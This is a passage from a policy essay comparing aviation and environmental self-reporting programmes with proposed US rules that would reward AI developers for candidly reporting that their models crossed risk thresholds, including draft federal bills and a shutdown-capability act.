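The programme has collected about two million reports and issued thousands of alerts. Its effect on safety is harder to measure. A joint government and industry safety team estimated that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but better cockpit warning systems and training also contributed. The number of reports cannot be used to tell whether flying has become more dangerous, because pilots also report more when they trust the programme more.

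Protecting companies that report their own violations is riskier than protecting pilots who do so. In 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA, under a separate programme for voluntary disclosure, that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying passengers on them for about another week, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. The disclosure protected the airline until whistleblowers exposed what had happened. The FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

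Pollution regulators offer companies a similar bargain. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive much of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that companies were more likely to report themselves when regulators were watching them closely, which suggests that leniency works best when a company thinks it might be caught anyway.

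AI regulators could copy much of this. A developer that made an honest mistake and rated a model too low would not be penalized if it promptly reported that the model might have crossed a threshold, but it would still have to add safeguards. The report could go to an agency that can't block releases. Keeping reports anonymous would be much harder than in aviation, because there are so few AI developers that rivals could often guess which model a report described.

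### Would the federal bills reward candour?

Politico published a draft bill on October 16 that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make frank ratings less risky for developers, since a high rating alone would not stop a release, though the government would probably use the rating as evidence.

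The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. A developer could therefore look for an evaluator likely to accept a low rating, so the draft would do little to expose ratings that are too low. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A stronger bill would not necessarily make developers more candid. Stricter rules for evaluators would make false ratings more likely to be exposed, but if officials could block models more easily, developers would risk more by rating their models honestly. The overall effect would depend on whether officials could also test and block models that developers had rated low.

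The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem because its main duty does not depend on a rating. The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A company would gain nothing under that duty by rating a model lower, but it would have a reason to do so if a high rating made an official shutdown order more likely.

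OpenAI has asked Congress for compulsory government evaluations, which would encourage developers to be candid because a low rating would not exempt a capable model from testing. It also wants Congress to create a system of independent assessors and to build on the state laws, which require companies to report serious safety incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, says voluntary reports have already proved insufficient and wants compulsory reporting with the power to investigate serious incidents. Aviation combines compulsory accident investigations with protection for people who report mistakes before an accident happens.

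A federal law could do the same by protecting companies that promptly and honestly report that a model may have crossed a threshold, withdrawing that protection if they hide evidence, and having officials test some models that developers rate as low-risk. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to do that testing.
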